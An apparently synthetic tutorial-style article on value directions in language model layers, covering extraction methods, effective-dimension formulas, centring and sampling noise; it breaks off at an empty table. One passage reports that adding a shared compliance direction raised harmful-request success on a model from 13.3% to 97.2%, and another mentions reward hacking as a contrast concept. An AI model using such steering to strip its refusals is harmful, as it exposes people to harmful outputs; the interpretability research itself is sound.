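# The effective dimension of value directions across model layers, and how to choose a layer for probing

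## What value directions are and how they are extracted at each layer

A large language model represents text as vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and updates them through a few dozen successive layers. Interpretability researchers have found that some human concepts correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. A value direction corresponds to a value such as care, loyalty or honesty, and texts that express the value lie further along it than texts that do not. Researchers monitor a model by measuring how far its internal vectors lie along a value direction, and steer it by adding the direction to those vectors while the model writes.

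Directions extracted for different values may not be distinct inside the model. If the directions for care, fairness and loyalty nearly coincide, monitoring all three gives almost the same reading three times, and the model separates moral text from neutral text without separating one moral concern from another. The effective dimension of a set of directions measures how many independent directions the set behaves as if it had. It depends on the formula, the texts used to extract the directions, sampling noise and the layer. Anyone who wants to monitor a value also has to choose a layer, and the best one differs by model and task.

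### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, describe the standard layer as a self-attention module followed by a multi-layer perceptron, with residual connections around them. Attention moves information between tokens, and the perceptron, or feed-forward module, works on each token separately. "Residual" means that a module adds its output to the token's vector and does not replace it. For token $t$ at layer $\ell$,

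$$h_{\ell,t} = h_{\ell-1,t} + a_{\ell,t} + m_{\ell,t},$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention module and $m$ the output of the feed-forward module. The residual stream is this running vector, which every layer reads from and adds to. Its length $d$ is the same at every layer: 2,048 numbers in the small open model OLMo-2 1B, 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. An activation is the value of the vector for a particular text at a particular layer.

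### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

Using value directions assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states that a property of a text $x$ corresponds, at least approximately, to a single direction $\hat d$ in activation space. The projection of the activation $h(x)$ onto this direction, $h(x)^\top \hat d$, changes monotonically with the presence of the property and so measures it.

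Park, Choe and Veitch formalised the linear representation hypothesis for binary concepts defined by pairs of words, such as male and female. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that their formulation applies only to the final layer, just before the model converts its vector into word probabilities. For the middle layers, where most work on values takes place, support for the hypothesis is largely empirical and depends on probing for the right concept. For example, the survey describes a board-game model that seemed to encode its stones non-linearly until researchers trained linear probes to tell "my" stones from "your" stones. These probes were 99% accurate at the fourth of seven layers.

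A successful probe also doesn't show that a value direction is a major feature of its layer. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) distinguishes two situations that give equally good scores. The concept may span the dominant directions of variation in the activations, or it may be real and linearly readable but account for only a small share of the variation, as can easily happen in a space with thousands of coordinates.

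### Two lists of values

Extracting value directions starts with a list of values. Most studies take theirs from one of two frameworks in psychology, both of which include claims about how the values relate to one another.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values describes ten motivational goals that recur across cultures. It arranges them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The table follows this order, so the values in the last and first rows are also neighbors.

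| Value | What a person who holds it prizes | Higher-order group |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people in one's own circle | Self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that upset others or break norms | Conservation |
| Tradition | The customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Conservation |
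| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | Conservation |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success through competence, by social standards | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Self-enhancement and openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |

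*Human Values in a Single Sentence* (2026) classifies text using a refined version of the theory, which divides the same circle into 19 narrower values such as "Universalism: concern". Because a circle lies in a plane, a model's value directions would differ from one another along only two dimensions if they reproduced Schwartz's arrangement exactly, whether the list had ten values or 19.

Moral Foundations Theory usually groups moral intuitions into five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) uses these five and mentions a recent revision that splits fairness into equality and proportionality. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) uses a version with liberty as a sixth. The theory predicts two clusters, the "individualizing" foundations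 that protect persons (care, fairness and, if included, liberty) and the "binding" foundations that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). Not all psychologists accept the list. The Theory of Dyadic Morality reduces moral judgment largely to perceived harm, and on that view one would expect the directions for different foundations to lie closer to a single axis.

### From texts to one matrix per layer

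Extraction begins with two groups of texts, one expressing the value and one serving as contrast. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) treat a concept and its antagonist as a unit, because the same concept yields different directions when contrasted with different opposites. One of their 1,036 pairs contrasts genuine goal pursuit with reward hacking, which means collecting credit without doing the task. For each pair, language models write 2,000 stories from a one-sentence description, half for the concept and half for its antagonist. Each story about the concept is matched with one about the antagonist, and both follow the same setup so that, ideally, they differ only in the concept.

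Other studies draw the contrast differently. Reblitz-Richardson pairs each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, syntax and topic. Yu and colleagues compare scenarios about one moral foundation with scenarios about the other foundations, or with breaches of social convention. Directions labelled "care" may therefore differ between the two designs, because the first contrasts care with neutral text and the second contrasts it with other moral concerns or breaches of convention.

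The next step is to run the model on every text and record the residual stream. A single forward pass gives the activations at all layers at once. The result is still one vector per token, and most methods need one per text, so the researcher pools. Reblitz-Richardson averages over the whole sentence. Scherbakov and colleagues average over each story after dropping its first 50 tokens. Yu and colleagues keep only the last token, where attention has had the chance to gather information from the rest of the text. Writing $T_x$ for the chosen tokens of text $x$, average pooling gives

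$$\bar h_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{|T_x|} \sum_{t \in T_x} h_{\ell,t}(x).$$

Two methods of turning the pooled vectors into a direction dominate the literature on values. The first is the difference in means. With $P$ for the texts that express the value and $N$ for the contrast texts,

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \bar h_\ell(x) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \bar h_\ell(x), \qquad \hat v_\ell = \frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}.$$

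The other method trains a linear probe, a linear classifier that estimates from an activation whether the text belongs to $P$. In its common logistic form the estimate is

$$p_\ell(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_\ell^\top \bar h_\ell(x) + b_\ell)}}.$$

Training fits $w_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ by minimising the average of $-y \log p_\ell - (1-y)\log(1-p_\ell)$, where $y$ is 1 for texts in $P$ and 0 for texts in $N$. The direction is the weight vector scaled to unit length, $\hat v_\ell = w_\ell / \lVert w_\ell \rVert$, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups.

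The methods give different directions whenever the activations vary more along some axes than along others. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, the group means differ by 1 on each, and the variance within each group is 4 on the first coordinate and 1 on the second. The difference in means weights the two coordinates equally. The best linear classifier for normally distributed groups divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights in the ratio 1 to 4, because the second coordinate separates the groups more reliably. The cosine between the two directions is about 0.86, an angle of about 31 degrees. In a real model, the classifier reweights thousands of coordinates this way.

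A less common method is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the axes along which a set of vectors varies most. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes subtracting the activations within each pair, centring the differences and taking the axis of largest variance. It also cites a report that the difference in means often recovers directions better than PCA. Zhang and colleagues depart further from the standard method by reading the output of the feed-forward module instead of the residual stream and skipping pooling during training. They also fit a penalised linear probe to relevance scores from 0 to 6 that GPT-4o assigned to every token. Their ten values, which include patriotism, curiosity and rest, differ from Schwartz's ten. These differences mean that a dimension computed from their probes would not be comparable with one computed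 from Schwartz vectors in the residual stream.

With $K$ values on the list, the extraction yields $K$ unit vectors at each layer. Stacked as rows, they form a matrix

$$V_\ell = \begin{bmatrix} \hat v_{1,\ell}^\top \\ \vdots \\ \hat v_{K,\ell}^\top \end{bmatrix} \in \mathbb{R}^{K \times d}.$$

For Reblitz-Richardson's six foundations in OLMo-2 1B, $V_\ell$ is a 6 by 2,048 matrix. The model has 16 layers, which gives 16 matrices and 96 directions in all. Because the rows are scaled to unit length, $V_\ell V_\ell^\top$ contains the cosine between every two directions. The scaling also discards how far apart the two groups of texts were, so a value that is only weakly present in the activations counts as much as one that is strongly present.

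### Two studies of Schwartz's ten values

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, extract value directions with probes. Their method, ConVA, contrasts texts in which someone acts on a value with texts in which someone acts against it. They first asked GPT-4o for such texts without further instructions. For "security", words like "digital" and "financial" appeared often in the positive texts and hardly at all in the negative ones, and the two sets shared only three of the 25 most frequent context words. A probe trained on those texts would partly learn to detect digital and financial topics instead of the value. Jin and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite each positive text into its opposite while keeping the scene, pronouns and sentence structure, which raised the overlap to 17 of 25 words. A hundred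 pairs per value were enough.

To steer, ConVA moves each activation along the value direction by the smallest amount that brings the probe's estimate up to a chosen threshold. It does so at every layer where the probe exceeds 90% accuracy on test texts, except the last five, where steering damaged fluency. A separate classifier switches the intervention off when the prompt is unrelated to the value. On Llama-2-7b-chat, three human raters judged that 79% to 87% of ConVA's answers gave priority to the intended value. Contrastive activation addition, a rival method that uses differences in means, scored 47% to 52%.

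The comparison does not isolate the effect of the two formulas, because ConVA also adapts the strength of the push to each token and the rival does not. The cosines that Jin and colleagues computed between value directions at layer 15 bear more directly on dimension. Values from the same higher-order group had similar directions, as Schwartz's circle of values would predict. But some opposing values, including security and self-direction, also had similar directions, which contradicts the circle.

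In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) extract value directions from the model's own answers. They collected 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots and had each model answer them under two conditions. In the intrinsic condition the system prompt was empty, and in the prompted condition it told the model to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value, agreeing with human annotators 91.5% of the time. Within each condition, the direction is the difference between the means of the two groups, so each value has two directions per layer.

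At layer 14, the intrinsic and prompted directions for the same value have positive cosines but are not identical. Han and colleagues split each pair into a shared axis and a contrasting one. The ten shared axes roughly match Schwartz's theory. Their first two principal components explain 72.5% of the variance, compared with 22% if all nine components were equal, and on these two components the values form clusters that match his higher-order groups. The contrasting axes do not reproduce Schwartz's circle of values.

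For each of the ten values, subtracting the intrinsic direction from the prompted direction leaves a difference vector. These vectors resemble each other, with a mean cosine of 0.476. Han and colleagues suspected that their common part was related to obeying instructions, and tested this on harmful requests accompanied by a system prompt that urged compliance. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, adding the common direction raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 13.3% to 97.2%. So all ten value directions extracted from prompted answers contain a compliance component, which is not one of Schwartz's values, and any count of their dimensions includes it.

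One of the study's side experiments tests how to pool tokens when extracting a direction. Directions averaged over all tokens of an answer raised the model's score for the value on Schwartz's questionnaire more than directions from only the first, middle or last five tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the intrinsic vector from all tokens raised the score by 1.42 points on a six-point scale, while the vector from the last five tokens lowered it by 1.34. This is evidence against last-token pooling for long free-form answers, but little evidence against it for the short vignettes of Yu and colleagues, where the last token ends a single scenario.

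The other experiment compares the two formulas on the same activations. Logistic probes separated the two groups of answers well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.95, but their weight vectors steered Qwen2.5-7B less strongly than the intrinsic directions did, by 1.72 points against 2.41. Han and colleagues also cite a theoretical result by Belrose that any linear direction able to predict a concept must align to some degree with the difference in means. The experiment is better evidence about steering than the comparison between ConVA and its rival, because fewer other things varied. It does not show which formula counts dimensions more accurately. A probe's weights reflect the reliability of each coordinate as well as the position of the value, so there is no reason to expect a matrix of probe weights to give the same count as a matrix of mean differences.

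### Four quantities called dimension

The word "dimension" attaches to four different things in this literature, and a figure for one of them says nothing directly about the others.

One sense of effective dimension is how widely a single vector's weight is spread over its coordinates. A value vector in Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 entries. One way to estimate how many of them carry most of its weight is the participation ratio, a formula for the effective number of contributors to a sum. A vector with equal weight on every coordinate scores 3,584, even though it is a single direction. Rotating the coordinate axes would also change the score, although it leaves the relations between value directions unchanged.

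A second use concerns how many directions one concept needs. Jin and colleagues acknowledge evidence that some concepts, such as hours, require at least a two-dimensional subspace, but they take their steering results as a sign that single directions are adequate for values. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tests this for truth. Each fact appears in four forms, affirmative or negated and true or false. Subtracting the mean for false statements from the mean for true ones gives one direction among affirmative statements, $t_A$, and another among negated statements, $t_N$. One direction serves for both if the two coincide; otherwise, the contrast $t_A - t_N$ marks a second one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single axis found without training separated true from false statements at layer 16 with an AUROC of 0.938, while a full linear probe reached 0.989. The AUROC is the probability that a random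 true statement scores above a random false one. The gap between these scores alone doesn't indicate a second dimension, because a linear probe also uses a single direction, only one that separates the statements better.

The intrinsic dimension of a layer's activations is separate from the dimension of its value directions. When a model processes thousands of texts, its activations at one layer form a cloud of points, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe that cloud locally. Calculating it requires no value labels. A value can be linearly readable and still account for little of the variation in the activations, so the cloud can have many dimensions where the value directions have few, or the reverse.

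Effective dimension here measures the remaining quantity, the span of a set of directions. This is the number of independent directions that the $K$ rows of the matrix $V_\ell$ amount to. A useful count has to take into account how unequally the rows fill the space they span. Rank, the standard count in linear algebra, does not reflect this. Directions estimated from a finite number of texts almost never fit exactly into a smaller subspace, so ten of them have rank ten even when every two have a cosine of 0.99.

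## How the effective dimension of a set of directions is computed

An effective dimension weights each axis by how much of the set lies along it, which rank does not. *Effective Dimensionality*, a tutorial for psychologists (Del Giudice, 2020), defines it as the number of perpendicular dimensions of equal weight that would produce the same overall overlap. It can be fractional. There are several formulas for it, and all of them can start from the cosines between the directions.

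### The cosine matrix and its eigenvalues

Omitting the layer index, let $G = VV^\top$ be the matrix of cosines between the $K$ directions at one layer. It is $K \times K$ whatever the dimension of the activation space, and its diagonal entries are all 1. Each of its eigenvalues, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_K$, corresponds to an axis in activation space and equals the sum of the squared projections of all $K$ directions onto that axis. It is also the square of the corresponding singular value of $V$. Because every direction has length 1, the eigenvalues add up to $K$, and $p_i = \lambda_i / K$ is the share of the directions' total squared length that lies along axis $i$.

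If all the directions are perpendicular, every eigenvalue is 1. If they are all the same, one eigenvalue is $K$ and the rest are 0. Sets found in practice fall in between, and the formulas differ in how they turn unequal eigenvalues into one number.

To see the differences, suppose six directions all have a cosine of 0.25 with one another. Every row of $G$ then sums to $1 + 5 \times 0.25 = 2.25$, so a vector of six equal weights is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.25. Any six weights that sum to zero give an eigenvalue of $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$, and there are five independent ways to choose them, so the other five eigenvalues are all 0.75. The leading axis, which all six directions share, accounts for 37.5% of the eigenvalues' sum, and each of the others accounts for 12.5%. (We calculated the figures for this example and its variations ourselves.)

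### Four formulas

**Threshold count.** The simplest method is to add up the largest eigenvalues until they reach a stated share of the total:

$$n_{90} = \min\Big\{m : \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \ge 0.9\Big\}.$$

Neuroscientists have long summarised brain recordings by counting the components needed to capture a chosen share of the variance. Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, compared 20 experiments in which a few components captured a large share of the variance across many neurons. One experiment needed only 12 dimensions for 993 recorded units. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) describes the method as a rule of thumb for deciding where to cut off a list of singular values, and Del Giudice says thresholds such as 80% or 90% are often arbitrary.

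In the example, five components carry 87.5% of the total, so the 90% count is 6. An 80% threshold would give 5. The 90% count is also insensitive to large changes in overlap. It stays at 6 as the shared cosine rises from 0 (perpendicular directions) to just under 0.4, and drops to 5 at 0.4.

**Participation ratio.** This formula needs no threshold:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

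*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language models' answers are, credits the participation ratio to Gao and colleagues and, before them, to Bell and Dean's *Atomic vibrations in vitreous silica* (1970). Bell and Dean studied how far vibrations spread through silica glass and found that most spread less widely than those in a perfect crystal. The name fits a measure of how many atoms take part in a vibration, and the same ratio can measure how many axes a set of directions spreads across.

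In the right-hand form of the equation, $\sum_i p_i^2$ is the chance of drawing the same axis twice in two independent random draws, where each axis has probability equal to its share. The participation ratio is one divided by that chance. In the example the chance is $0.375^2 + 5 \times 0.125^2 = 0.219$, which gives a participation ratio of 4.57. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) describes the ratio as the rank reduced by a penalty for the unevenness of the spectrum. With $r$ nonzero eigenvalues that have mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, the ratio equals $r/(1 + s^2/\mu^2)$. Squaring the shares gives large eigenvalues more weight, so the participation ratio depends mainly on the dominant axes and only weakly on a long tail of small ones.

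**Entropy-based effective rank.** Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank* (2007), wanted a version of rank for signal-processing problems in which an algorithm has to adjust parameters until a matrix loses rank. Rank moves in whole steps, so standard numerical optimisation cannot minimise it. They replaced it with the exponential of the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly a total divides among its parts:

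$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The effective rank lies between 1 and the rank, and equals the rank only when all nonzero shares are equal. Roy and Vetterli illustrate it with four variables in a ring, where neighbours have a correlation of $\rho$ and opposite variables have a correlation of $\rho^2$. As $\rho$ rises from 0 towards 1, the rank stays at 4 while the effective rank falls steadily. We calculate that it is 3.08 at $\rho = 0.5$. In the example of six directions, the effective rank of the cosine matrix is 5.30. Entropy gives small eigenvalues more influence than the participation ratio does, so the two formulas differ most when the spectrum has a long tail of small eigenvalues.

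Roy and Vetterli compute the shares from the singular values of the matrix the user supplies, without squaring them. For $G$, the singular values and eigenvalues are the same. For $V$, the singular values are the square roots of those eigenvalues and are more even, so the result for the example rises from 5.30 to 5.84. Work on language models uses both versions. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) uses the singular values of a matrix of activations. Li, Agrawal and colleagues use the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. Both papers cite Roy and Vetterli.

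**Stable rank.** This formula divides the total by the largest eigenvalue alone:

$$\mathrm{srank} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\lambda_1} = \frac{1}{p_1}.$$

*The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* also calls the stable rank the "numerical rank", and explains that a small disturbance of the matrix hardly changes it but can change the ordinary rank. Del Giudice credits Kirkpatrick with proposing the same ratio as a measure of dimension in 2009. In the example, the stable rank is $6/2.25 = 2.67$. Any two sets with the same largest share have the same stable rank, even if the remainder is divided among two axes in one set and fifty in the other. Del Giudice considers the measure too insensitive for most practical purposes.

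Apart from the threshold count, these formulas belong to one family, as Del Giudice shows using the Rényi entropies, a generalisation of Shannon's. Written directly as a dimension, the family is

$$n_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}.$$

Setting $q = 0$ and counting only nonzero shares gives the rank. The limit $q \to 1$ gives the entropy-based rank, $q = 2$ gives the participation ratio, and the limit $q \to \infty$ gives the stable rank. A larger $q$ gives the largest shares more influence, which lowers the result unless the nonzero eigenvalues are all equal, in which case all four measures agree. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) uses Jensen's inequality to derive part of this ordering, that the participation ratio never exceeds the entropy-based rank.

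The formulas can give very different results on real data. Del Giudice applied them to 30 facets of personality measured in 617,180 Americans. From one correlation matrix he obtained 17.47 with entropy, 10.78 with the participation ratio and 4.44 with the formula for stable rank, all of which are valid results. He recommends the entropy version for general use and the participation ratio for a more conservative figure or a lower bound. The participation ratio has another advantage for value directions, because calculating it requires only the cosines and not the eigenvalues.

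### The participation ratio from the cosines alone

The sum of the eigenvalues of a matrix is its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. For $G$ this is $K$. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is the trace of $G^2$, and because $G$ is symmetric this equals the sum of the squares of all its entries. The diagonal contributes $K$. The other $K(K-1)$ entries contribute their number times their mean square, so writing $\overline{c^2}$ for the mean squared off-diagonal cosine,

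$$\sum_i \lambda_i^2 = K + K(K-1)\,\overline{c^2}.$$

Dividing $K^2$ by this sum gives

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\,\overline{c^2}}.$$

In the example, this gives $6/(1 + 5 \times 0.0625) = 4.57$, as before. The identity is exact for unit vectors, even when the cosines differ.

Neuroscientists apply a more general form of the formula to the covariances between neurons, because neurons differ in variance. The version in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* separates the average covariance from the spread around it. For unit vectors, the same separation gives $\overline{c^2} = \bar c^{\,2} + s_c^2$, where $\overline{c^2}$ is the mean squared cosine, $\bar c$ is the mean cosine and $s_c$ is the standard deviation of the cosines. The participation ratio therefore can't be calculated if a paper reports only the mean cosine.

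Suppose the six directions form two clusters of three, as Moral Foundations Theory predicts for its individualizing and binding foundations. If the cosine is 0.625 within each cluster and 0 between clusters, the mean cosine is still 0.25, but the eigenvalues are now 2.25 (twice) and 0.375 (four times).

| Formula | All cosines 0.25 | Two clusters, mean cosine 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% count | 6 | 5 |
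| Entropy-based rank of $G$ | 5.30 | 4.17 |
| Participation ratio | 4.57 | 3.37 |
| Stable rank | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The stable rank does not distinguish the two sets because their largest eigenvalues are equal. The participation ratio distinguishes them but does not identify the clusters, because a value of 3.37 could also come from six directions whose pairwise cosines are all about 0.40. Del Giudice warns that an effective dimension does not describe a set's shape, so a set with an effective dimension of 2 need not be close to a plane.

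Because the identity squares the cosines, their signs also don't affect the effective dimension. Reversing a direction, so that it points towards betrayal instead of loyalty, changes the sign of its cosines with the others but leaves the eigenvalues of $G$ unchanged. This no longer holds if the researcher first subtracts the mean direction.

### Subtracting the mean direction

The directions in a set often share a common component. Centring removes it by subtracting the mean direction $\bar v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \hat v_i$ from each row of $V$. The inner products after centring can also be computed from the cosine matrix $G$ alone. They are the entries of $HGH$, where $H = I - \frac{1}{K}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ and $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones.

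How much centring removes depends on the mean cosine. The squared length of the mean direction is

$$\lVert \bar v \rVert^2 = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,\bar c}{K},$$

and this is also the share of the set's total squared length that disappears. In the example it is 0.375, which is exactly the share of the leading axis. In sets whose cosines are only roughly equal, the expression still approximates that share closely. Reblitz-Richardson compared it with the observed share in three sets of six probe directions and found agreement to within 0.01. A high share for the first component is thus not separate evidence of a common component when the mean cosine is already known.

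After centring, the example has five eigenvalues of 0.75 and one of 0. Four of them make up only 80% of the remaining total, so the 90% count is 5. The other formulas also give 5, which is the maximum for six centred vectors because they sum to zero, so any five determine the sixth. Centring therefore also lowers the effective dimension of six perpendicular directions from 6 to 5, even though they have no overlap to remove.

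The centred figure therefore contains no information about the size of the common component. If the six directions had cosines of 0.95 with one another, centring would leave five equal eigenvalues of 0.05, and every formula would again give 5. The 90% count in the six-foundations study has this limitation because it comes from the centred matrix. Reblitz-Richardson notes that 5 is the ceiling and takes it only as a sign that the directions have not collapsed into one. The evidence against collapse is the low cosines rather than the count, since nearly identical directions can also give a count of 5.

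Whether to centre depends on the question. Centring is appropriate for studying how values differ from one another, because the common component contains no information about those differences. In a simple model of Schwartz's circle, ten directions are spaced evenly around a circle and share a common component that accounts for half of each direction's squared length. The uncentred eigenvalues are 5, 2.5 and 2.5, which give a participation ratio of 2.67. Centring leaves two equal eigenvalues and a participation ratio of 2, the dimension of the circle's plane. Centring also makes the two clusters in the earlier variation easier to see. The axis between them carries 60% of the remaining variance, compared with 20% for any axis in the set with equal cosines, and the participation ratio is 2.5 instead of 5.

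Someone who wants to know how many separate readings a set of monitors provides should not centre the directions. Each monitor projects an activation onto its original direction, including the common component, so six monitors that share a large component will tend to rise and fall together. The same applies to steering with the original directions. In both cases, the centred figure would describe different vectors from the ones in use.

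Centring also makes the result depend on the sign of each direction. Reversing three of the six directions in the example leaves the uncentred participation ratio at 4.57 but lowers the centred one from 5 to 3.77. The three reversed directions largely cancel the others in the mean, so subtracting it removes little of the shared axis. The centred ratio is meaningful only if all the directions are oriented the same way, for instance from vice to virtue in each pair.

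Subtracting the mean activation, unlike subtracting the mean direction, has no effect on $G$, because shifting every activation by the same amount leaves a difference in means unchanged. Centring is usual, however, when measuring the dimension of a set of activations or embeddings. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* computes its dimensions on centred embeddings so that they describe the spread of the answers and not their shared mean. Its main comparisons also hold without centring, but the values are smaller because the mean dominates the uncentred spectrum.

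*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) uses both conventions, centring activations before computing the participation ratio but applying the formula to weight matrices without centring. Researchers can also choose a convention without noticing, because standard PCA routines subtract the mean and a plain singular value decomposition does not.

### Longer lists give larger figures

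Six moral foundations, ten Schwartz values and sixty traits can have very different effective dimensions even if their directions overlap to the same degree, because the sets differ in size. In the table, every pairwise cosine is 0.25, only the number of directions changes, and the directions are not centred.

| Number of directions | Stable rank | Participation ratio | Entropy-based rank of $G$ | 90% count |
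|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 9 |
| 60 | 3.8 | 12.8 | 36.0 | 52 |
| Limit as the list grows | 4 | 16 | none | none |

As $K$ grows, the 1 in the identity's denominator matters less, and the participation ratio approaches its ceiling of $1/\overline{c^2}$, here $1/0.0625 = 16$. *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity* derives the corresponding limit for neurons, the squared mean variance divided by the mean squared covariance. The entropy-based rank has no such limit, because the many small eigenvalues together keep 75% of the total, and adding directions splits that share among more of them. With 60 directions, the 90% count is nearly 14 times the stable rank, although both are computed from the same cosines.

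Del Giudice's personality data show the same effect. Putting his participation ratio of 10.78 for 30 facets into the identity gives a typical (root-mean-square) correlation of about 0.25. The facets overlap about as much as the six directions in the example, and their participation ratio is more than twice as large only because there are five times as many of them.

Dividing by the length of the list does not solve the problem. Mechanistic Validity's *E08 — Participation Ratio*, a guide to the measure for analysing parts of neural networks, mentions a normalised version that divides by the largest possible value. For a set of directions that maximum is $K$, and at a cosine of 0.25 the normalised figure falls from 0.76 for six directions to 0.21 for sixty. Solving the identity for the overlap works better:

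$$\overline{c^2} = \frac{K/\mathrm{PR} - 1}{K - 1}.$$

This calculation gives 0.0625 for every uncentred row of the table. It also distinguishes sets that have the same participation ratio but overlap by different amounts. Ten directions with a participation ratio of 4.57 have a root-mean-square cosine of about 0.36, so they overlap considerably more than six directions with the same ratio.

Adding a direction can lower the participation ratio. Adding an exact copy of one of the six directions lowers it from 4.57 to 4.26, because the axis of the duplicated value now carries more of the total, while the rank stays at 6. The effective dimension can also fall without any change in the model when a revised list splits one value into two that have nearly the same direction in the model. This might happen when fairness is split into equality and proportionality.

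The result therefore depends on the list of values as well as the model. Gao and colleagues prove that the complexity of a task sets an upper bound on the dimension of the brain activity recorded during it, so recording more neurons eventually stops adding dimensions unless the task becomes more complex. Finding more dimensions among value directions similarly requires adding values that overlap less with those already on the list.

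### What authors need to report

The same name can refer to different measures. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) reports an "effective rank" for eight directions that represent styles of reasoning, and calculates it with the formula for the participation ratio. *Differential Functionalism* uses the same name for the same formula, but Roy and Vetterli's effective rank is the exponential of an entropy. "Participation ratio" is also ambiguous. Scherbakov and colleagues apply it to the coordinates of single concept vectors, so their medians, which are in the hundreds, are not comparable with figures for a set of directions.

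Authors should give the formula and specify which numbers go into it, because squaring at the wrong point changes the result substantially. A routine that expects the direction matrix $V$ squares the singular values it finds. If a researcher gives it the cosine matrix $G$ instead, it squares numbers that are already squares, and the participation ratio of the example comes out as 2.28 instead of 4.57. For a threshold count, authors should also report the threshold.

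Whether the vectors have unit length matters just as much. Herrmann and colleagues define their measure on the stacked differences in means, which can differ in length. If one of the six directions in the example were three times as long as the others, the participation ratio would fall from 4.57 to 2.11 with every cosine unchanged. Del Giudice describes the equivalent choice between correlations, which give every variable the same weight, and covariances, which let the most variable ones dominate. Either choice is valid, and keeping the lengths makes sense if a value that moves the activations further should count for more. However, the result is not comparable with one from unit vectors.

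Authors who report an effective dimension also need to state the number of directions, the list of values, the layer, how they pooled tokens, the contrast texts, and how they extracted the directions. They also need to state whether they subtracted the mean direction and, if they did, which way each direction points.

If a paper published its cosine matrix, readers could recover most of this. The matrix has only 15 distinct cosines for six values and 45 for ten, so it fits in a small table. A reader can use it to calculate all four measures for unit vectors, with or without centring, and can drop values from a longer list to match a shorter one. If the paper also gives each vector's original length, the reader can calculate the measures for the unscaled vectors too.

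## How sampling noise and the choice of contrast distort the figure

Effective dimension is calculated from the cosines between value directions, but researchers have to estimate each direction from a limited number of texts, measured against a chosen contrast. Sampling noise usually lowers the cosines, which raises the effective dimension. Using the same contrast set for every value raises the cosines and lowers the dimension. Either distortion can change the figure several-fold, and either can occur even when classification scores are good.

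### Noise makes directions look more independent

Suppose the difference in means for value $i$ comes out as $v_i + e_i$, where $v_i$ is the difference that an unlimited supply of texts would give and $e_i$ is the sampling error. A second estimate from separate texts has the same $v_i$ and a new error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, errors that point in random directions are almost perpendicular to one another and to every $v_j$. (Two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size.) The errors therefore lengthen the estimated vectors but add almost nothing to the inner products between them. The cosine between two equally noisy estimates of the same direction is

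$$r_i = \frac{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \lVert e_i \rVert^2},$$

and the observed cosine between two different values is

$$c_{ij}^{\text{obs}} = \sqrt{r_i r_j}\; c_{ij}.$$

If all the directions are equally reliable, every observed cosine is $r$ times the true one. The identity for the participation ratio then becomes

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\, r^2\, \overline{c^2}}.$$

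As $r$ falls to zero the ratio rises to $K$, so 20 vectors of pure noise count as 20 independent values.

Scherbakov and colleagues measured this agreement for their 1,036 concepts in three models by extracting each direction twice from separate stories. We calculated the last column of the table for 20 directions whose true cosines are all 0.5, using their results to set $r$ to 0.43 in the first row and 0.92 in the second.

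| Stories per pole | Median agreement between two versions | Median AUROC on new stories | Participation ratio of the 20 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
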